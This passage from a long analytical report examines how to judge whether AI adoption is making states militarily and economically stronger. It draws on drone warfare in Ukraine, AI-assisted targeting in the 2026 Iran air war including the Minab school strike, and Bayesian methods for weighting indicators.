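answer in 20 weeks: (20 × 30% + 6 × 75%) ÷ 26 ≈ 40%

The same drone is worth much less to the slower army. Ruzic puts adversaries' adaptation cycles at 6 to 18 months.

Individual cases are more informative. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones with fixed radio frequencies that Russian jammers easily blocked. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while working on a version that resists jamming. The 18th Airborne Corps noticed that its algorithms performed worse as the weather changed, and its developers quickly improved them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well they would keep up with an enemy trying to defeat each fix.

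AI may also affect how long an advantage lasts. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer. If so, a lead in guidance software could last longer than a lead in airframe design.

### Biddle's case for tactics

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that new technology explains much about results in war. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), he argues that armies adapt to new weapons, mainly by spreading out, taking cover and hiding, which removes much of the weapons' theoretical advantage. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, and few people at the time called the tank obsolete.

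Biddle also estimates that Ukrainian artillery, aided by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per 100 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle sees this as a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per 100 rounds each year, not a revolution. But the estimates include no figure between the 1940s and 2022, so the increase from three to eight could have been gradual or come all at once with drones. The estimate for Ukraine also relies on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties and predates AI guidance. Jajcay broadly accepts that drones of all kinds now cause 60% to 70% of casualties, so artillery is no longer the best place to look for a change.

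The Carnegie Endowment (2026), by contrast, argues that developments in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how armies fight. Territorial gains so far give that view little support, at least as a measure of who is winning. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation*, describe 2024 as a year of minimal territorial gains despite enormous losses. They treat mission command, the practice of letting junior leaders decide how to carry out an order, as no less important than any technology.

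Biddle's argument is a good reason to check for better training and tactics before crediting AI. It also makes the results harder to interpret. If AI drones force Russian soldiers to travel in small groups, kills may fall just as the drones become most useful, because an army that can't gather its troops has trouble attacking. Counting only kills would miss this effect, so it helps to record how many soldiers and how much ammunition still reach the front.

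### Why cyber gains are hard to see

Outsiders may find no trace of a good cyberattack, whereas a drone strike usually leaves a wreck or a video. A spy who reads an enemy's messages wants to keep the theft secret, and the victim often has reasons to say nothing. Successful defence is even less visible, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

Recorded incidents can therefore mislead in both directions. Suppose a state makes 100 intrusions a year and its rivals detect 40% of them. AI then helps it make 200, but they are stealthier and the rivals detect only 20%:

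100 × 0.40 = 40

200 × 0.20 = 40

The number of recorded intrusions has not changed, although successful intrusions have risen from 60 to 160. If the defenders had used AI to detect a larger share of the same intrusions, the record would show an increase in attacks when there was none.

Tests of AI's cyber abilities are easier to find than evidence of its effects. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* finds that defence benchmarks mostly concern text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

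### What a good test needs

CSIS's article on evaluation recommends *uplift studies*, in which people do the same task with and without AI. It also calls for realistic conditions, including degraded ones, and for armed forces and suppliers to agree on shared rules. Applied to the cases above, that could mean:

| | Targeting headquarters | Guided drones | Cyber operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
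| Comparison | Two similar teams with the same satellite data, one without AI | The same crews and drones, with guidance turned on for flights picked at random | Similar teams attacking copies of one network, with and without AI |
| Result to count | Correct and mistaken targets per hour | Targets disabled per drone launched | Time to reach a set goal, and whether defenders noticed |
| Pressure to include | Decoys, false reports and lost connections | Jamming, bad weather and moving targets | Defenders who also have AI |

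Testers should define success beforehand, count contractors as staff, and include every attempt in the results, even when a drone never takes off. The Pentagon has made the first of these tests harder to arrange by putting funding at risk for exercises that don't use AI.

Turning guidance off in combat could lead to deaths, but while guidance modules are scarce, some units go without them anyway, so the army could draw lots to decide which of several comparable units get them first. By the usual statistical standards, about 130 flights with the modules and 130 without would be enough to tell a 43% hit rate from a 60% one. Ukraine claimed an average of more than 2,000 drone strikes a day in 2025, so it could run such a test in days and repeat it whenever Russia changes its jammers or decoys.

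## The 2026 Iran war as a test case

The air war against Iran lets an analyst follow military AI from daily use to a political result, although it wasn't a controlled test. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American staffs used Maven throughout a 38-day bombing campaign. Officials have published many figures for the strikes, and outsiders can observe much of what followed, such as missile fire and shipping. Working out how many of the strikes happened because of AI is much harder.

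### The pace of the strikes

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, whom Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* quotes. Stanley gave the total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Breaking Defense reported:

13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 340 a day

Two intermediate counts show how the pace changed. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, and ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *Iran* reports 6,000 by 12 March.

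| Period | Targets struck | Rough daily rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 76 hours | Nearly 1,000 | 310 |
| From then to 12 March | About 4,000 | 450 |
| Remaining 25 days | About 7,000 | 280 |

The first day was about three times as busy as the average day. Aircraft and missiles were already in place, and planners had time to prepare. The first-day figure, which most accounts of the war quote, is therefore a poor guide to the pace the United States could keep up, with or without AI.

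### What to compare the first day with

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the first day "nearly double the scale" of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. If Cooper was counting targets, that would mean a little over 500 targets in 2003, though "scale" could also mean aircraft or bombs. Just Security cites an account of the 1991 war with Iraq by David Deptula, one of the campaign's planners.

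| Comparison | Targets in a day | 2026 first day as a multiple | Maven used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS's implied limit before Maven | 100 | 10 | No |
| Opening of the 1991 war | Over 150 | Up to 7 | No |
| Opening of the 2003 war | Just over 500 (implied) | Nearly 2 | No |
| Raids in Iraq and Syria, February 2024 | Over 85 | About 12 | Yes |

American forces struck more than 100 targets in a day in 1991, so CSIS's figure can't be a limit on strikes. It may come from a claim about a different quantity. CSIS cites a book on Project Maven in which an anonymous official says that image recognition makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a fivefold gain. Multiplied together, those gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but the first day of strikes in Iran was only about twice as large as the first day in Iraq in 2003. Either the official exaggerated, or something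 other than finding targets limited the number of strikes.

Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap with 1991. In the first 100 hours, American aircraft used slightly more than 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, or about one per target. That suggests officials were counting individual aim points, while the 1991 plan may have counted whole sites. An airfield with eight aim points could therefore count as one target in 1991 and eight in 2026.

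Airwars reports that Maven helped identify targets for the 2024 raids on militias and Iraqi government-aligned forces. Maven also supported the attack on Iran, which was about 12 times as large, mostly because the president ordered a war rather than a reprisal.

The 2003 war is the best of these baselines, because it also opened with a large, planned attack using many precision weapons. But the near doubling reflects everything that changed in 23 years. A fairer comparison would divide the number of targets by the number of aircraft and missiles available in each war. If the 2026 force was smaller, targets per aircraft or missile rose by more than the total did.

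### Separating AI from aircraft and prepared lists

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the first day's tempo as beyond what humans could achieve alone. That claim is too strong if planners in 2003 managed half that tempo without Maven. The paper's claim that AI seems to have enabled the pace is more persuasive.

Intelligence staff did much of the targeting work before the war. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that they build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A database of that size could have supplied all the targets for the first day. AI may have helped to build or rank it, but that would have saved time before the war rather than on the first day.

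Reports disagree about what Claude contributed. The Washington Examiner reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number at roughly 1,000 on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped people work with Maven's other parts and didn't recommend targets itself. Even if the higher figure is right, it may include targets that analysts had entered years earlier.

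The gain for individual analysts could still be large. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such software his staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven cut the gathering to half of their time, they would have about 17 times as much time for analysis. Cukor has a stake in the project's reputation, and some of this gain would come from connecting databases rather than AI.

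More analysis doesn't lead to proportionally more strikes, because a campaign can go only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose that staff can prepare 300 targets a day without AI and 1,500 with it, and that the available aircraft and munitions can strike 450. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

without AI: the smaller of 300 and 450 = 300 a day

with AI: the smaller of 1,500 and 450 = 450 a day

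Target preparation becomes five times faster, while the number of strikes rises by half. Israel's involvement also makes Maven's effect harder to measure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) attributes the first 1,000 targets to a joint American and Israeli attack, and Maven may have played no part in the strikes on any that Israel hit.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children among the dead, and other reports put the total death toll between 150 and 175.

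The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command.

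Accounts of why nobody caught the mistake have different implications for AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". Those warnings were built into the software for developing targets, so on this account the software flagged the problem and people dismissed it. The Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder summarises it, reported that planners missed an analyst's note about changes at the site because their systems didn't share information. In that case, better software might have prevented the strike.

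Bloomberg's account of the strike on an Iranian school is the most critical of AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account as attributing the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, although its own headline names only AI. RUSI calls the strike a human error, but thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in handling the target.

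These accounts are compatible. AI probably didn't create the false label, which was years old, but relying on AI may have made people less likely to notice it. Defense One argues that Maven let staff choose targets faster than they could check them. That explanation is weaker for a target on the first day, because the record had been out of date for about a decade. If a proper check takes an analyst two hours:

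1,000 targets × 2 hours = 2,000 hours

Fifty analysts could do that in five eight-hour days, so a shortage of staff or a decision to skip checks seems a better explanation than the speed of the software.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its inquiry. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for their release. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff to wait until after the 3 November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings.

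### How often the targeting was wrong

One known mistake isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House claimed all the targets were legitimate, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. An error rate of 1% would mean 130 mistaken strikes. If a headquarters works twice as fast at the same error rate, it makes twice as many mistakes in the same time.

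Air Force Times reports that Maven correctly identifies about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identify 84%. These figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report of Pentagon data. They predate the war by two years and measure how well Maven recognises objects, not how well it chooses targets, so they don't supply the missing rate. Analysts are also supposed to check the software's labels, so a 60% recognition rate doesn't mean that 40% of the strikes on Iran hit the wrong place. Anyone using the figures would need the original test, including what objects and images it covered.

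The school also shows why a high score on such a test wouldn't be enough. A model could have recognised the building correctly and still passed it on as a target because the database listed it as military.

### Missiles, drones and shipping

The clearest military gain was against Iran's ballistic missiles. Two weeks into the war, Shashank Joshi of The Economist told ChinaTalk that launches had dropped substantially because Iran struggled to bring out launchers without losing them. He considered the hunt for these launchers far more successful than the 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scud missiles. Maven should help most with tasks like finding a launcher and hitting it before it moves. But Iran may also have been saving missiles, and better sensors would have made the hunt easier even with older software.

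Iran's drone launches stayed high. Its Shahed drones are easy to hide, and though they cost only tens of thousands of dollars each, they destroyed much more expensive radars. Iran also had some help from AI. A Shanghai company, MizarVision, published satellite images of American forces in the region with AI-generated labels, and Iran later struck some of the sites and equipment in those images. On 1 or 2 March, drones destroyed a $500 million American radar in Jordan, where MizarVision had labelled the air defence batteries. Iran might have found the radar anyway, but the case shows how a weaker state can use AI without building its own Maven.

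Those drones also helped Iran close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. The figures come from two ship-tracking companies, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | Crossings a day |
| --- | --- |
| Before the war | About 120 |
| 1–10 June | Fewer than 5 |
| 18 June, the day after an initial peace deal | 25 |
| One Sunday in July, as American strikes resumed | 6 |

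The first three figures come from MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026) and the last from The Jerusalem Post's *Shipping traffic in Strait of Hormuz slows as US strikes Iran*. The US blockade of Iranian ports, in place since 13 April according to AFP's *What we know about Iran-US deal to end war* (2026), also contributed to the low figure in early June. But traffic rose after the deal and fell when fighting resumed, and in late November O'Connor still described the strait as effectively blockaded.

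In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco explain how both sides could achieve their aims. The United States fought a war of destruction, hitting air defences, ships and missile sites from high altitude, while Iran fought a war of disruption, using cheap weapons to make shipping too dangerous to insure. Iran's threats also pushed American aircraft and carriers too far back to guard a 21-mile strait, though they could still strike Iran. One drone can deter a tanker owner, so striking more targets each day did little to solve that problem.

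### Uranium, the regime and a settlement

Bombing can wreck an enrichment plant, but it takes people on the ground to establish where the uranium is. Inspectors had already lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium before the 2026 war. The last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, is for 13 June 2025, at the start of an earlier American and Israeli bombing campaign (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still couldn't get into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

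The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Just Security reports that observers consider Mojtaba at least as hardline as his father and that the Revolutionary Guards may have become stronger. Killing Khamenei before any bargaining began also meant that the United States could no longer use its most powerful threat, which was to kill him.

The United States and Iran signed an initial deal on 17 June. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, while Washington waived sanctions and let Iran sell oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The ceasefire broke down in July. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) found in August that two big diplomatic efforts had produced pauses but no lasting agreement. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

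Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded just before the June deal that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Turse gives little weight to the damage to Iran's navy and missile forces, which was among the official military aims, but the conclusion is better supported for the goals concerning Iran's uranium and regime.

### Did AI multiply American power or produce too many targets?

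The favourable reading is that AI made American forces much better at the job their leaders gave them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that the war showed AI can help forces find and strike targets faster, provided analysts know when to question its output. Cooper said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. On this view, politicians are responsible for the political failure, because a targeting system can't set a war's aims.

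Critics reply that fast targeting can replace strategy. Joshi compared the Pentagon's target counts to the body counts of the Vietnam War, because both measure what a force does rather than what it achieves. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. According to Just Security, the first strikes came faster than Iran could respond, but no follow-on operation was ready to exploit the confusion, so the advantage soon faded.

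As critics say, the strikes didn't produce the political results Washington wanted, but that doesn't show that AI caused the failure. Bombing often disappointed its advocates long before AI. Just Security notes that German arms production kept rising through 1944 despite Allied bombing, and that a study of more than 30 air campaigns found bombing worked best when it convinced an enemy that its military plan couldn't succeed. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) likewise describes Iran as another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided". A slower campaign against the same targets would probably also have left the strait closed.

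To blame AI, critics would need evidence that leaders started the war, or kept bombing, because Maven could supply so many targets. Feldstein offers a judgement about what leaders believed but no documents that show it. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, suggests that the success of Trump's earlier uses of force, including the raid on Venezuela, was another source of overconfidence.

AI could still have weakened the United States by helping it use up weapons faster. At roughly one munition per target, striking an extra 100 targets a day uses 3,800 munitions over 38 days. By August, dwindling stocks of munitions and interceptors had raised concerns. If striking the extra targets didn't change the outcome, it left the United States less prepared for its next war, and China's leaders can take that into account.

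### Which steps of conversion the war shows

The war leaves little doubt about capability and deployment. It is also good evidence of integration, since staffs relied on Maven to run strikes across a whole theatre during the heaviest period of its use, though this doesn't prove they needed it. AI probably sped up targeting and could plausibly have helped suppress missile launches, but the public evidence isn't good enough to quantify its contribution to either.

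Whether the campaign increased American power depends on whether power means resources or the ability to get results. Iran lost ships, launchers and air defences, while the United States used munitions that it can't replace quickly. As for results, the United States was no closer to securing the uranium in November than in February, and far fewer ships were passing through Hormuz.

The Pentagon could reduce the uncertainty about AI's effect without revealing how Maven works. It could publish the share of targets that staff found after the war began, the median time from sighting a launcher to striking it, and the same two figures for 2003.

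## Combining the indicators into a judgement

The evidence from the Iran war was strong for some steps of conversion and weak for others, and most cases are similarly uneven. Averaging all the indicators, as national rankings do, would let many weak ones outweigh one good test. A better method is to weight each indicator by how well it distinguishes cases where AI is making a state richer or stronger from cases where it isn't.

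### A procedure in six steps

Northland, the invented country with heavy AI investment, can serve as the example.

1. Write down the claim and the best rival explanation for the same facts. The claim might be that since 2026 AI has made Northland richer, or its army more effective, than it would otherwise be. The rival is that Northlanders buy and use a lot of AI without getting more done.
2. Choose two or three indicators for each step from capability to power. Any more would mostly measure the same things again.
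3. Record a baseline for each indicator before the result arrives.
4. Decide in advance which results would change the probability, by how much and by what date.
5. Note who produced each figure, what they gain from it, and how old it is when it appears.
6. Update the probability, then check which item moved it most.

The rival explanation is necessary because most evidence fits both explanations. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Similarly, chip purchases would rise if AI were making Northland stronger, but also if its companies were investing in a bubble. Heuer advises trying to disprove each explanation rather than confirm a favourite.

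Setting a test in advance matters most when people could read any result as good news. Brookings argues that if productivity stays low while AI use is heavy, the benefits may be taking forms that GDP misses, such as better quality. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if much of the use were worthless. Without a test set beforehand, no result could count as evidence against conversion.

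A primer from the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggests asking who wrote a report, for what purpose, whether the information is first-, second- or third-hand, and whether a different kind of intelligence supports it. It also recommends judging the information before considering who supplied it, so that a source's poor reputation doesn't lead analysts to dismiss a good report. This order works well for official claims too. Graham's figure of 2 million weekly GenAI.mil users looked doubtful before anyone considered the official's motives, because it conflicted with another official count.

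### Ten indicators

The lags and the ratings for manipulation in this table are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Step | Source | Lag | Ease of manipulation | What a rise would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months between two countries' best models | Capability | Epoch AI | Weeks | Medium, since developers can train to the test | The leader is pulling ahead |
| Share of AI chips doing useful work | Input to capability and deployment | Cloud companies, China's industry ministry | Months, if published | Easy without an audit | Less waste, but the work could be anything |
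| Regular military users | Deployment, perhaps integration | Defence ministry | Weeks | Easy | Staff keep returning, perhaps under orders |
| Share of firms using AI | Deployment, perhaps integration | Census Bureau, Eurostat | Weeks to a year | Hard, though new wording can shift it | AI is spreading, but perhaps not deeply |
| Permanent military budget lines | Integration | Budget documents | Up to a year | Medium | The force expects to need AI for years |
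| Older systems closed and posts changed | Integration | Unit notices, GAO | Months to years | Hard | Units' work depends on AI |
| Correct targets per hour, compared with a similar team without AI | Effect | Exercise evaluators | Months, if published | Medium, since organisers choose the scenario | AI helps in that scenario |
| Output of firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms | Effect | Linked survey and tax records | One to two years | Hard | AI probably makes firms more productive |
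| Total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for effort | Effect | San Francisco Fed | Months, then revisions | Hard | The economy gets more from its inputs, for whatever reason |
| Usable equipment and munitions, relative to a rival's | Power | Defence ministries, intelligence estimates | Months to years | Easy for a secretive state | The state could fight for longer, with or without AI's help |

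An analyst who chose indicators for their reliability alone would choose the wrong ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), rates trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals, and forecasts of AI's economic impact as weak ones. Those ratings are reasonable for the study's purpose, which is to forecast when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. But an analyst who used them to judge whether AI capability is becoming power would go back to tracking compute and investment.

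User counts are easy to inflate but still worth including. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* points out that software teams can't get any impact from AI without some adoption, though adoption doesn't guarantee impact. Low use is therefore much better evidence against conversion than high use is for it.

### Likelihood ratios

The update on the PLA headquarters multiplied the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival explanation is true. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's account of CIA research on the method, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2, and even odds of war become 2 to 1.

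A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly matters, however dramatic it sounds. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an Israeli minister describes the country's economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst sees a 99% chance of such a remark if Israel is planning to attack Syria and an 80% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.24, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to only 12%.

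The same arithmetic shows why high and low use deserve different weights. Suppose heavy use of a military AI system has a 95% chance of appearing if the system helps and a 60% chance if it doesn't:

heavy use: 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6

light use: 0.05 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.13

Heavy use raises the odds by a little more than half, while light use cuts them to an eighth.

### A worked update

Suppose an analyst gives the claim about Northland even odds and then receives four results. All the percentages are invented.

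| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More military users | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A permanent budget line | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| A sound exercise in which the team with AI does better | 60% | 20% | 3 | 5.4 |
| Flat TFP | 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Odds of 3.8 to 1 are a probability of 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or 79%.

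But the analyst may have counted something twice. If the ministry won its budget line by pointing to its growing number of users, the two results are largely the same evidence. Schweitzer asked analysts who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them. Keeping the 1.5 and dropping the 1.2 gives:

1.5 × 3 × 0.7 = 3.15, or 76%

The correction is small because both items were weak evidence. Counting the exercise twice would distort the judgement far more. Double counting may have occurred if several indicators rose after the same announcement or trace back to the same office.

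The result depends mostly on the exercise. If the organisers scripted it so that the team with AI would win, its ratio is 1, and the probability falls from 76% to 51%. The starting probability also matters. An analyst who began at 30% would finish at 57% instead of 76%.

The 76% figure combines two different results. The military evidence alone gives odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%, while flat TFP lowers the probability of the economic half of the claim from 50% to 41%. It would be better to report the two separately, as Ding does with innovation and diffusion.

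Likelihood ratios can also change as evidence accumulates. Under the rival explanation, soldiers either ignore AI or use it and fight no better. User growth is useful evidence early on because it makes the first possibility less likely. By September 2026, about half a million Pentagon staff were using AI nearly every day, according to official figures that Harper reported. Further growth there is about as likely whether or not AI helps soldiers fight better, so its ratio is now close to 1. Zlotnick describes the same problem with troop movements. If a large country has already been threatening its neighbour for weeks, it might move troops to the border either to invade or to add pressure.

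Old evidence loses value. Each time Schweitzer's group recalculated, it dropped older items and used only evidence from a fixed period. An analyst of drone warfare could likewise drop hit rates recorded before the enemy introduced its latest jammer.

This method has a modest record. Schweitzer's office at the CIA used it in the mid-1970s to track possible wars. It correctly pointed to no war, and did so earlier than the analysts' intuition, but peace is usually the more likely outcome. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) found that brief training made 43 analysts' probabilities more consistent with Bayes' theorem, the rule behind these updates, but consistency doesn't make the guesses that go into the calculation more accurate.

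### When a measure becomes a target

Evidence loses value when people have a reason to produce it, so a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). In 2026, for example, some Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use, according to press reports described in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon had told them the figures wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway.

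At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days:

60 trillion ÷ 85,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 24 million tokens per worker per day

That is more than 90 times the estimated average for Maven users on their busiest day of the Iran war, but this is not evidence that Meta's staff got 90 times as much done. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies soon stopped the tracking.

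Setting such targets can still be good management. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive, and DORA thinks leaderboards can get hesitant developers started. A manager may reasonably accept a worse measure in return for faster adoption, but an outside analyst should then give that measure less weight.

The Pentagon has done something similar. DefenseScoop described Hegseth's mandate for practically all employees to use GenAI.mil. The mandate made user growth likely whether or not the tool helped. Zlotnick warns against mistaking a cause for a symptom. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. A careless analyst could have taken his warnings as a sign that missiles were on their way, although Kennedy presumably hoped to deter them. An order to use AI is likewise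 a cause of its use, so it helps predict what staff will do but doesn't show that they find AI useful.

A measure may be distorted if it jumps just after an order or deadline, or if use rises but the results that use should affect don't change.

### Spending, delay and secrecy

Roytburg reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, up from just under $400 billion in 2025. The extra $300 billion is a cost, not a gain in American power. Even profits can be misleading, because they can include gains that don't come from producing anything. In one set of results, nearly half of Amazon's profits came from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic.

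Payments from customers are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of more than $70 billion a year by May 2026. But customers can also spend before they know what they are getting. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and later capped its employees' token spending, according to Fortune. If the only figures behind a claim about national strength are amounts of money spent, the analyst probably hasn't measured an effect.

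The opposite error is to call AI a failure before its effects could have appeared in the data. Even simple figures can take months to be published. For example, a GAO finding about staffing at the Pentagon's responsible-AI office described the situation in February 2026 but appeared in the news in October (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

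An analyst can allow for this by giving the same result a different ratio each year. Flat TFP one year after wide adoption in Northland might have a 76% chance if AI is helping and an 80% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 0.95. After five years the chances might be 20% and 80%, a ratio of 0.25. With the budget line and the exercise unchanged, the probability would be 81% after one year and 53% after five. Writing down both ratios at the start makes it harder for a believer to keep extending the deadline, or for a sceptic to bring it forward.

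Unequal disclosure also distorts comparisons between states. JPMorganChase observes that neither Washington nor Beijing has much incentive to disclose its progress or constraints, so their actual positions often stay hidden until an event exposes them, as the release of DeepSeek's R1 model did in January 2025. Because the Pentagon still publishes far more than the PLA, counting published successes favours the United States, while counting published failures favours China. For example, Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts, but no public auditor produces such figures for the PLA.

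A military's silence about its AI use is weak evidence of low use if it would probably stay silent either way. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the PLA publishes no user count if its units use AI heavily, and a 98% chance if they don't. The missing count then lowers the odds of heavy use by only about 3%. When most of one country's column in a comparison table is blank, the comparison may mislead. The analyst can either limit it to the kinds of evidence available for both countries or give a wider range of estimates for the secretive one.

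### Why indicators shouldn't trigger policy automatically

Analysts can decide in advance which results would change their judgement without tying policy to those results. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems had already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. One reason, they argue, is that the right threshold is hard to specify beforehand. People also dispute what a milestone means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

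The history is weaker evidence than it seems. Governments had generally not promised to act on those milestones, so their history doesn't show how a threshold that did commit them to act would work. The other arguments are better, and Goodhart's law strengthens them. If crossing a threshold released money or brought sanctions, people would have a reason to manipulate the figure so that it did or didn't cross.

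Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Even a trigger that only starts a review needs a careful definition. OpenAI's figure of 46%, for example, is the success rate on research tasks of a certain length, not the share of all research that agents have taken over, so it can't be compared with the 50% threshold. For Northland, a suitable trigger might be two exercises with proper baselines in which AI shows no benefit. That result would start a review, and ministers would still decide what to do.

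The same probability can also justify different actions. A defence ministry could sensibly prepare for a rival's new AI weapon if it had a 20% chance of working, but a finance ministry would be reckless to plan its borrowing around a 20% chance of faster growth. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, while policies on jobs and training can wait for observed economic effects, provided the government has built the means to respond.

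### The missing data that would help most

If the probability of conversion starts at 50%, one more report of user growth, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise it to 55%. A good study of effects, with a ratio of 5, would raise it from 50% to 83%, and an equally strong study pointing the other way would lower it from 50% to 17%. Better evidence on effects is therefore worth much more than more frequent counts of users.

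For the economy, the most valuable addition would be records that follow the same firms before and after they adopt AI. Brookings recommends using payroll records and data that match employers with employees to see how adoption relates to jobs and wages. The Census Bureau could link its AI survey to these records and to firms' sales and purchases, so researchers could also measure output. They would need several years of data from before adoption, because well-run firms may adopt AI first. The Labor Department's planned AI Workforce Research Hub, which involves the three main economic statistics agencies, could publish the results without naming any firm.

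The biggest gap in the military evidence is the lack of published baselines from exercises. CSIS reports that studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but that only about 2% concerned defence. It proposes a shared repository of military tests, with measures such as decision time saved and errors avoided. The Pentagon could publish these figures for similar teams with and without AI while keeping the scenario secret. GAO would check them more credibly than the office that runs the system. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office could also help if it filled more of its ten posts, seven of which are empty.

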